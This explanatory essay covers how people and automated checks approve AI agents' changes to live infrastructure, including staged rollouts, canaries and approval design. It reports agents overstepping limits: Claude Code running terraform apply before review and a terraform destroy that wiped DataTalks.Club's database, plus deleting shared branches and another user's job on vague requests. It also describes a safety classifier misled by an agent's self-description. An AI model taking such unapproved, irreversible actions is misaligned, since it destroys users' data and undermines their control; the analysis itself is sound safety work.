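People respond differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans. The agent writes the plan itself, whereas Terraform computes its plans.

The difference between 39% and 3% suggests that people examine a plan more carefully than they examine one more command. It does not show that they are better at finding danger in a plan, because a user might reject one that solves the wrong problem or would produce code they dislike. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment with dangerous steps hidden in plans, and Anthropic did not report one.

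People can also miss a dangerous step in a long plan if most of the other steps are harmless, although a single plan is less tiresome to review than 50 prompts. Alibaba's engineers, for example, overlooked an error among 46 groups of changed paths when using network simulations.

Too many requests for confirmation can also cause a queue. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis encountered more than 7,000 traffic lights that were out. The cars were designed to treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested a confirmation check first. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road. During the power cut, requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them, and delayed cars added to the congestion. Hochstein assumes that people handled the checks, though Waymo did not say so explicitly.

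### Does automatic review do better in real work?

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

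This comparison is weaker than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, but they show that some serious harm occurred in sessions where people were approving the agent's actions.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

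Anthropic found that the classifier did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the output of its tools. The company suspects that the longer record was harder to read and that the agent's description of its own work influenced the classifier. This is only indirect evidence about people, but they might be affected in the same way, since an approval request often includes the agent's explanation, as in Microsoft's example of the slow application.

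Despite the experiment, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Anthropic compared auto mode with how people typically respond to prompts, and it acknowledges that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier could make things worse. However, it is hard to keep people careful after dozens of harmless requests.

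### When a request covers more than the user meant

People can also approve a task without knowing which actions the agent will take to complete it. In one example that Anthropic based on its internal log of such incidents, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). Claude listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

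In Anthropic's account, the user gave the instruction and the agent chose which branches to delete. The request was clear enough to start work but too vague to authorise a permanent deletion. A list of the selected branches would have exposed the misunderstanding if the user had read it before the deletion, but that preview was missing.

In another example, a user told Claude to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster. Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to somebody else. The user could have read a preview and still missed the mistake, because the job's name would have looked about right and only the owner's name would have revealed the problem.

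### DataTalks.Club: an unread plan

The clearest public case involves Terraform. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data and machine-learning engineering. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He had added that site to the Terraform configuration that already managed the course platform to save about $5 to $10 a month, according to Java Tech Enthusiast in *How a Tiny Cost‑Saving Decision Wiped Out 2.5 Years of Data*.

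The two sites therefore shared a network, servers and other equipment. Claude Code ran `terraform apply`, the command that carries out changes, before Grigorev had reviewed the plan. Fortune (2026) traces the later deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete.

The destructive command was `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything Terraform has on record. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* reports that it ran after an outdated copy of that record had replaced the current one. The command deleted the course platform's network, its servers and its database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automatic snapshots were deleted too, so Grigorev could not restore the database from one.

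The command consists of two words and does not mention a database. Before deleting anything, Terraform normally lists the affected objects and asks for confirmation, although an option can skip that question. The end of the list might have looked like this invented example:

```
  - aws_db_instance.course_platform   will be destroyed
  - aws_ecs_cluster.shared            will be destroyed
  - aws_lb.course_platform            will be destroyed
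  - aws_vpc.shared                    will be destroyed

Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 31 to destroy.
```

Anyone who expected to remove a few duplicates should have stopped at the first line. Under the grades used for the twenty outages, this harm was visible in computed effects. But Grigorev may not have seen such a list. According to the AI Incident Database, the destroy command "was allowed to run", which could mean that Grigorev approved it without seeing the list or saw the list and did not take it in. The earlier `apply` command is a clearer case, because its plan was available but unread.

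In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev admits relying too much on the agent. Amazon restored the database after about 24 hours, but Grigorev had to upgrade to a support plan that added 10% to the bill. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes a series of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. Grigorev teaches Terraform, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain those decisions.

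## What should an AI agent's approval rest on besides the preview?

Grigorev might have saved the course database by reading Terraform's plan, but careful reading cannot prevent harm that a plan doesn't show. An approval can also set conditions that help even when the reviewer misses the danger, such as a limit on how many machines receive the change at first.

### How much can a reviewer catch?

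In a made-up example, an agent proposes 10,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful, and only 2 of those 10 look harmful in the diff. A reviewer catches 80% of the visibly harmful changes and wrongly rejects 1% of the safe ones. On average, the reviewer stops 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 harmful changes and blocks 9,990 × 0.01, or about 100, safe ones. Only about one rejection in 63 is correct, so the agent's users will probably come to see the reviewer as an obstacle.

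A richer preview helps if people read it:

| What the reviewer sees | Harm visible in | Share of visible harm caught | Harmful changes stopped | Harmful changes that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | 2 of 10 | 80% | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Diff, with no visible harm missed | 2 of 10 | 100% | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Diff and computed effects | 7 of 10 | 80% | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Diff and computed effects, read as Anthropic's testers read prompts | 7 of 10 | 13.6% | 1.0 | 9.0 |

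Adding a change's computed effects to the preview helps far more than reading the diff perfectly. But an inattentive reviewer with that preview stops fewer harmful changes than a careful reviewer with only the diff. A longer preview may also contain more details that look alarming. If it raised the share of safe changes rejected from 1% to 3%, the reviewer would block about 300 safe changes.

Now suppose that every approved change goes to 1% of the system first, and that automatic checks stop nine in ten of the harmful ones there. A reviewer who sees only a diff still approves 8.4 harmful changes, but about 7.6 of them affect just 1% of the system. The total damage equals about 0.9 full outages, compared with 4.4 for the richer preview without staging. If the checks catch only half of the harmful changes, the damage rises to 4.2 full outages, and staging loses almost all of its advantage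 over the richer preview. How well such checks work in practice therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the preview.

### How a staged rollout works

Companies differ in the details, but a staged rollout usually follows these steps:

1. The team decides in advance which measurements indicate health, such as error rates or crashes. It also sets the order in which groups of machines receive the change, the waiting time after each group, and what happens if a check fails.
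2. The rollout software applies the change to a small group and leaves comparable machines alone.
3. It waits until the machines are using the new setting and any harm has had time to appear.
4. It compares the changed machines with the others. If they are doing worse, it restores the old configuration and alerts the team.
5. Otherwise, it applies the change to a larger group and returns to the third step.

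The engineers in Meta's podcast episode describe a fast and a slow rollout. In the fast rollout, a change spends 10 to 15 minutes on test machines and 10 minutes in one region before it goes everywhere. The slow rollout takes a couple of hours on average, because some services need up to an hour and a half to pick up new settings. Some programs read certain settings only when they start, so Meta restarts them during the test. Romano considers these startup settings the riskiest at the moment, because a rollout can finish before the programs have read the new value.

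False alarms limit how many checks a company can use, because a change has to pass every check and each one occasionally fails on a safe change. In a hypothetical example from @Scale, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three canary tests. Adding three more tests cuts the chance to 23%, and dropping the least reliable one raises it to 76%. Meta finds the unreliable tests by running each one on a change to a setting that no program reads. Such a change can't do harm, so every failure is a false alarm. Skipping the worst tests removed over 60% of the unreliability in the affected runs, but Meta has since had one large incident that a skipped test might have caught.

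Engineers who expect false alarms also tend to retry. Romano describes a setting that crashed every machine it reached. The engineer who wrote it assumed the failed test was a false alarm and ran it again. Meta's software now compares repeated attempts, and here it detected the same pattern of failures each time and warned the engineer to stop.

Retrying a rejected change is risky even with a good test. If a canary misses a particular bad change one time in ten, and attempts are independent, the change has a 27% chance of getting through in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten. An AI agent can retry indefinitely, so the software around it should limit the number of attempts and count earlier failures against the change.

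### The record at Microsoft

The most detailed published figures are several years old. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes software that monitored rollouts across Microsoft's Azure cloud and stopped the bad ones. A change went through three trial environments, then a lightly used region, then a busier one, and finally the remaining regions in two halves. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, so the main difficulty was working out which one had caused a failure.

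Gandalf flagged a rollout as a possible cause if failures began after it and occurred on the machines that had received it. It gave less weight to failures that had also occurred beforehand. A fast analysis covered the hour before and after each deployment and took about five minutes. A slower one covered 30 days to find delayed harm. In one case, Gandalf correctly traced machine crashes to a networking software update made 24 hours before they began.

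Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf detected 155 critical failures in the software on the machines that host customers' programs. Its alarms about that software were correct 92.4% of the time, and no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. It stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before they reached production.

Going by Li and colleagues' counts, Gandalf caught 95% of the bad rollouts in Azure's control plane. It raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false, and missed 2 real problems, so it caught 37 of 39. Li and colleagues report that it caught 99.8%, but that seems to be the share of all 1,200 or so deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing.

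Even 95% would make the calculation's assumption of nine in ten look reasonable. But Microsoft's engineers evaluated their own system, Gandalf, and their figures cover only the kinds of change it monitored.

Gandalf also blocked an update to the service that manages virtual machines. The responsible team insisted that the failures were unrelated to the update, and the release manager overrode the block. When Gandalf blocked the update again at the next stage, the team investigated and found that the update was at fault. Some customers at that stage had noticed problems, but the update never reached full production.

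Meta publishes fewer numbers, and its examples are mixed. Tests on less than 1% of traffic exposed one faulty change that would have taken down most of the company's advertising services. Another change, at Instagram, reached four regions and caused errors for users before engineers identified and reversed it.

### Cloudflare since its 2025 outages

Two outages in late 2025 led Cloudflare to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software. It finished that programme, Code Orange, in April 2026, according to its completion report. A new tool called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors health and reverses it automatically if necessary. Teams can use it for any kind of setting, including the feature file behind the November outage and the off switch behind the December one.

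Cloudflare also changed its programs to keep using the last good version of a file when they can't read a new one. If there isn't a good version, the program either lets traffic through with reduced functions or blocks it, depending on which the team has judged to be safer. In November 2025, this would have given customers outdated bot detection instead of error pages. Maurer's *Fail at Scale* describes an earlier example at Facebook, whose configuration system kept the old settings and alerted the operators when an update was invalid. This protection works even if the preview and the rollout both miss the fault.

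Some Cloudflare services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers. Changes to Workers, which runs customers' own programs, go to free customers first. A fault should therefore affect only a small percentage of free customers before the software reverses the change.

The evidence that the programme works is still limited. Cloudflare makes a good case that the new system would have caught both 2025 outages early, but it designed the system to catch those two. The programme also contributed to the February 2026 outage, because the faulty task was meant to replace manual work that Cloudflare considered risky, as Tuber and Trumic explain.

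Gradual release may also not cover settings that customers change themselves. In December 2025 these changes still reached the whole network within seconds, and the commitment in the completion report applies only to internal changes. Fastly's outage began when a customer changed a setting.

### When a staged rollout fails

A Google outage in April 2016, which is not among the twenty in the tally, shows that a canary can work perfectly and still fail to stop a change. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine Incident #16007* (2016) gives the sequence, in Pacific time:

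1. At 14:50, engineers removed an unused block of internet addresses from the network configuration. Google had made such changes before without trouble.
2. One configuration file reflected the removal before another did. The management software noticed the mismatch and should have kept the old configuration. Because of a bug, it produced a new one without any of the addresses that Google's cloud machines used.
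3. The software tested this configuration at one site, and the canary correctly found it unsafe. A second bug kept that result from reaching the program that was pushing the change, so the push continued.
4. Site after site stopped announcing the addresses. Google's network sent the traffic to the remaining sites, so most customers noticed nothing.
5. At 18:14, a service announced from fewer sites failed in one Asian region. Engineers investigated it as a local problem.
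6. At 19:07, the last site received the configuration. Within two minutes, more than 95% of incoming traffic was lost.

The engineers reversed the most recent network changes before they knew the cause, and service returned at 19:27. The rollout had taken more than four hours, which should have been enough time to stop it, but the network routed around failed sites, which hid the damage until none were left. Google decided to monitor the loss of spare capacity directly, even while the service still works. A safer push program would also continue only after receiving an explicit pass, so that a lost result stops the rollout.

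A staged rollout did not catch the defect that caused Microsoft's 2026 outage. The July update spread around the world over several weeks, and Microsoft saw no problems at any stage, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The load that triggered the defect did not arrive until November. Microsoft also divides its infrastructure into regional units that should contain a failure, but a separate fault prevented them from doing so. Deccan Chronicle's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026) adds that the traffic and hardware in Microsoft's laboratory tests differed from real conditions.

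In at least four of the twenty outages in the tally, some form of staged rollout failed to catch the fault. In Cloudflare's outage of June 2022, the early locations had an older design than the later ones. The health checks on Azure Front Door ended too soon. At Google in 2025 and Microsoft in 2026, the faulty code reached every region before anything triggered it. A staged rollout tests only the conditions present in the early groups before it expands, so those groups should include each important type of machine, customer and network design. Even then, it is unlikely to find a defect triggered only by traffic that arrives a month later.

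### What should an approval specify?

An agent's request for approval could include five items besides the preview:

- **Reach.** How much of the system can the change affect now, and how much if the first stage goes well?
- **Reversibility.** Can anyone restore the previous state, including the data?
- **The path for undoing the change.** Which connections, logins and tools does the reversal need, and could the change break them?
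- **An abort condition.** Which measurement will stop the change, and who or what is watching it?
- **An expiry time.** When does the approval lapse if the agent hasn't acted?

Counting machines or users can badly understate a change's reach. Maurer describes a new service offered to only 1% of users. If its response time rises from one millisecond to one second, requests from those users can take up all the server's capacity for parallel work. If the other requests take about a millisecond each, the slow 1% use about ten times as much of that capacity as all the others combined. Rogers deleted a filter on a distribution router, and the resulting flood brought down the network's core. An estimate of reach should therefore include whatever the changed part shares with the rest of the system.

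Reversibility deserves the most attention because staging cannot replace it. DataTalks.Club had only one course database, so nobody could have tested the deletion on a small share first. An operator can make many deletions reversible by switching the resource off first and keeping the data for a few weeks. An agent could then do the clean-up, and a person would have to approve only the final deletion.

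The expiry time addresses the stale plans described earlier. An approval should cover one version of a plan and lapse if the live system changes in a way that affects the plan. The ability to undo a change can also lapse, as Microsoft found with its July update.

The agent can draft the request, but other software should fill in as many of these items as possible, because an agent that has misunderstood a system will probably also be wrong about what its change will affect.

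### Running OpenAI's outage through the gate

OpenAI's outage of December 2024 is a hard test because no ordinary preview would have shown the harm. The new telemetry service overloaded the control planes of OpenAI's clusters, and cached DNS answers hid the failure for about 20 minutes. An approval request with the five items might have looked like this invented example:

```
Change        Install the telemetry service on every machine in a cluster
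Reach         Now: 1 large production cluster
              Later: all clusters, after the first one passes
Reversible    Yes, by deleting the service
Undo needs    The cluster's control plane
              WARNING: the new service sends requests to the control plane
Abort if      Control-plane load rises by more than 20%, name lookups fail,
              or either measurement is missing
Wait          40 minutes (machines keep DNS answers for about 20)
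Expires       In 2 hours, or if the plan changes
```

A tool could have produced the warning by comparing what the reversal needs with what the new service uses. The service's permissions would probably have shown that it contacts the control plane. The warning would have given engineers a reason to arrange another way to remove the service, though it would not have predicted the overload.

With these limits, probably only one cluster would have failed. Engineers could have moved its traffic elsewhere and repaired its control plane.

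This example benefits from hindsight. OpenAI's engineers had checked processor and memory use but not control-plane load, so they might well have chosen the wrong abort condition. The limit on reach and the 40-minute wait would still have helped, because programs in that cluster would have lost the ability to find each other once the caches emptied, and OpenAI's existing ordinary health checks would have detected the problem.

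The same form would have done little to prevent Microsoft's 2026 outage. The July update was reversible and passed every stage. In November, a request to reroute Teams traffic through the gateways that also served Exchange Online would have looked routine and reversible. An abort condition based on unresponsive gateways might have prompted an earlier response, but the extra traffic was only one of several causes.

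### Agents that can undo their own actions

Researchers have started building agents that can undo their own changes when repairing cloud systems. STRATUS, a system from 2025, uses several AI agents to diagnose and fix faults. Its central rule, transactional no-regression, is that an attempted repair must not leave the cloud system worse off. If the cloud system gets worse, STRATUS reverses the agents' actions, and they try something else. On two sets of test problems, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. An agent that can undo a failed attempt can try an uncertain repair without adding to the original problem.

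Undoing changes is harder in real systems. An undo can't retrieve permanently deleted data, and it may overwrite changes a colleague has made to the same system in the meantime. In a metastable failure, restoring the old configuration doesn't end the overload. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of recent research, compares the rule in STRATUS to an ordinary rollback. It notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test installations.

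*Rebooting Microreboot*, a design from April 2026, restricts the agent before it acts. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) gives agents only seven types of repair action, and the process works as follows:

1. One agent studies the fault but can only read information.
2. Another proposes a repair made up of the permitted actions.
3. A small conventional program checks the scope of the repair, its type and any conflicts with other repairs. If it rejects the proposal, it explains which rule the proposal broke, and the agent may try up to three times.
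4. A further agent reviews the accepted proposal and can still reject it.

The operator therefore doesn't have to trust the agents to follow the rules, because they can request only permitted actions. A permitted action can still do harm at the wrong moment. Restarting a service is usually safe, but at peak load it can empty a cache and start an overload.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026) supports putting the limits in the underlying system. The researchers gave an agent several ways to control a network, from low-level commands to prepared procedures that carry out a whole task as a unit. The agent completed more tasks with the prepared procedures, but the type of control did not affect how often it damaged other customers' networks, because the network kept customers separate whatever the agent did. When tasks went wrong, the agent tended to give up without harming other customers' networks.

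This was a small pilot, with 20 trials per type of control on the basic task and only four when the researchers introduced faults. Even if none of four trials causes damage, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate of damage extends to 49%.

Better tests of agents are becoming available. *SREGym* (2026) tests agents on realistic failures in live systems, so their commands have real effects. *InfraBench* (2026) evaluates agents by risk as well as by the part of the infrastructure they work on. Measuring risk separately matters because an agent can repair the original fault but damage something else.

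An operator can use a similar trial run for its own changes. The agent makes the change in an isolated copy of the system, the operator's tests run there, and the agent then undoes the change. The person approving the change sees the results of both the tests and the undo. A rehearsed undo is better evidence that a change is reversible than an agent's statement, although the copy will differ from production in the usual ways.

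### A person for every change, or automatic limits?

A person may know things that no measurement includes, such as that a sale starts in an hour or that a colleague is halfway through moving the database. The user may also have meant something narrower than the agent assumed, as in the request to clean up old branches. Requiring approval for every change slows the agent down, which limits the damage if it has misunderstood its task.

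Automatic limits can fail too, as they did when Google lost a canary result in 2016 and when Facebook's audit tool malfunctioned in 2021. One bug in a limit can affect every change that relies on it, which is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice and have a person review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

The main argument for fewer prompts is that people have limited attention. In the example with 10,000 changes, reviewing each for two minutes would take 333 hours. If automatic limits handled 9,500 of them, a reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each of the other 500 and finish in 167 hours. A limit on how much a change can affect also stays equally effective when reviewers are tired.

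The number of changes is growing as well. Romano points out that if AI triples the number of changes and each one stays as risky as before, incidents will triple too. They will also take longer to diagnose, because more changes will go out at the same time. Romano doubts that AI-written code will become reliable enough to compensate. Aghav says Meta is looking for ways to speed up automated changes, since their risk can be more predictable than that of human-written changes.

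Automatic limits seem better suited to small, reversible changes, while human approval seems better suited to permanent deletions, changes with wide reach, and changes to the limits themselves. The safety of this arrangement depends heavily on how the software sorts changes into these groups. Microsoft's advice to let its Azure agent act alone on the kinds of proposal that teams consistently approve has the same weakness as Rogers' risk algorithm. People may repeatedly approve a kind of change because it is usually harmless, or because they have stopped reading the proposals. Sorting changes by how bad the worst outcome would be, and whether anyone could reverse it, avoids this problem.

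Gergely argues in *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* that a full staged rollout makes little sense for small companies because it slows product development and every release. That is reasonable for a company with a handful of servers. But backups that an agent can't delete, deletion protection and a short expiry time are much less of a burden, and they would have helped DataTalks.Club more than a canary.

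### Delay and urgent security fixes

Staging can take a long time. More than 20% of the Azure rollouts that Li and colleagues studied lasted over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. At Meta, a slow rollout may combine a hundred or more changes. If the combination failed, engineers used to need at least 8 to 10 hours to find the bad change, and everyone else's changes had to wait. Meta now uses AI to pick the five changes most likely to have caused the failure and tests those first. Gandalf, an automated system, cut full deployment time by more than half, mainly because teams no longer had to discuss every suspicious failure by email.

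Waiting does the most harm when attackers are already using a security hole. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one change in 1,000 is harmful, a full outage costs $1 million, and staging prevents 90% of that damage. Staging then saves an average of $900 per change, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. Delaying a fix for a hole under attack might cost more. But engineers write urgent fixes in a hurry, so more of them may be faulty. If one in 50 is harmful, staging saves an average of $18,000 per fix.

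Such fixes are becoming more common because AI models have found thousands of vulnerabilities in recent months. The US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said authorities blamed the November 2026 outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and other organisations on companies' patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit Microsoft's outage well, because the company had hardly rushed its July update.

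Operators can shorten the stages in an emergency without skipping them. In early 2018, Microsoft had to update millions of machines quickly to protect them from Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws. It set Gandalf to raise an alarm at the slightest sign of trouble and assigned enough engineers to investigate every alarm. This let the update move fast but required far more staff time than a normal rollout.

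Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when one step of an urgent fix skipped gradual rollout. The company was releasing its protection against the React flaw gradually, but it switched off an internal testing tool everywhere at once. Requests began failing immediately, so changing one busy data centre first and waiting even a minute would very probably have exposed the error.

The same applies to repairs during an outage, which are a likely job for AI agents. In November 2026, Microsoft's restarted servers kept failing as soon as traffic returned. Engineers then isolated some of the infrastructure to test a possible repair before applying it more widely, according to company statements collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026). Microsoft later restored service gradually, checking stability at each stage. It said this took longer but helped prevent another collapse.
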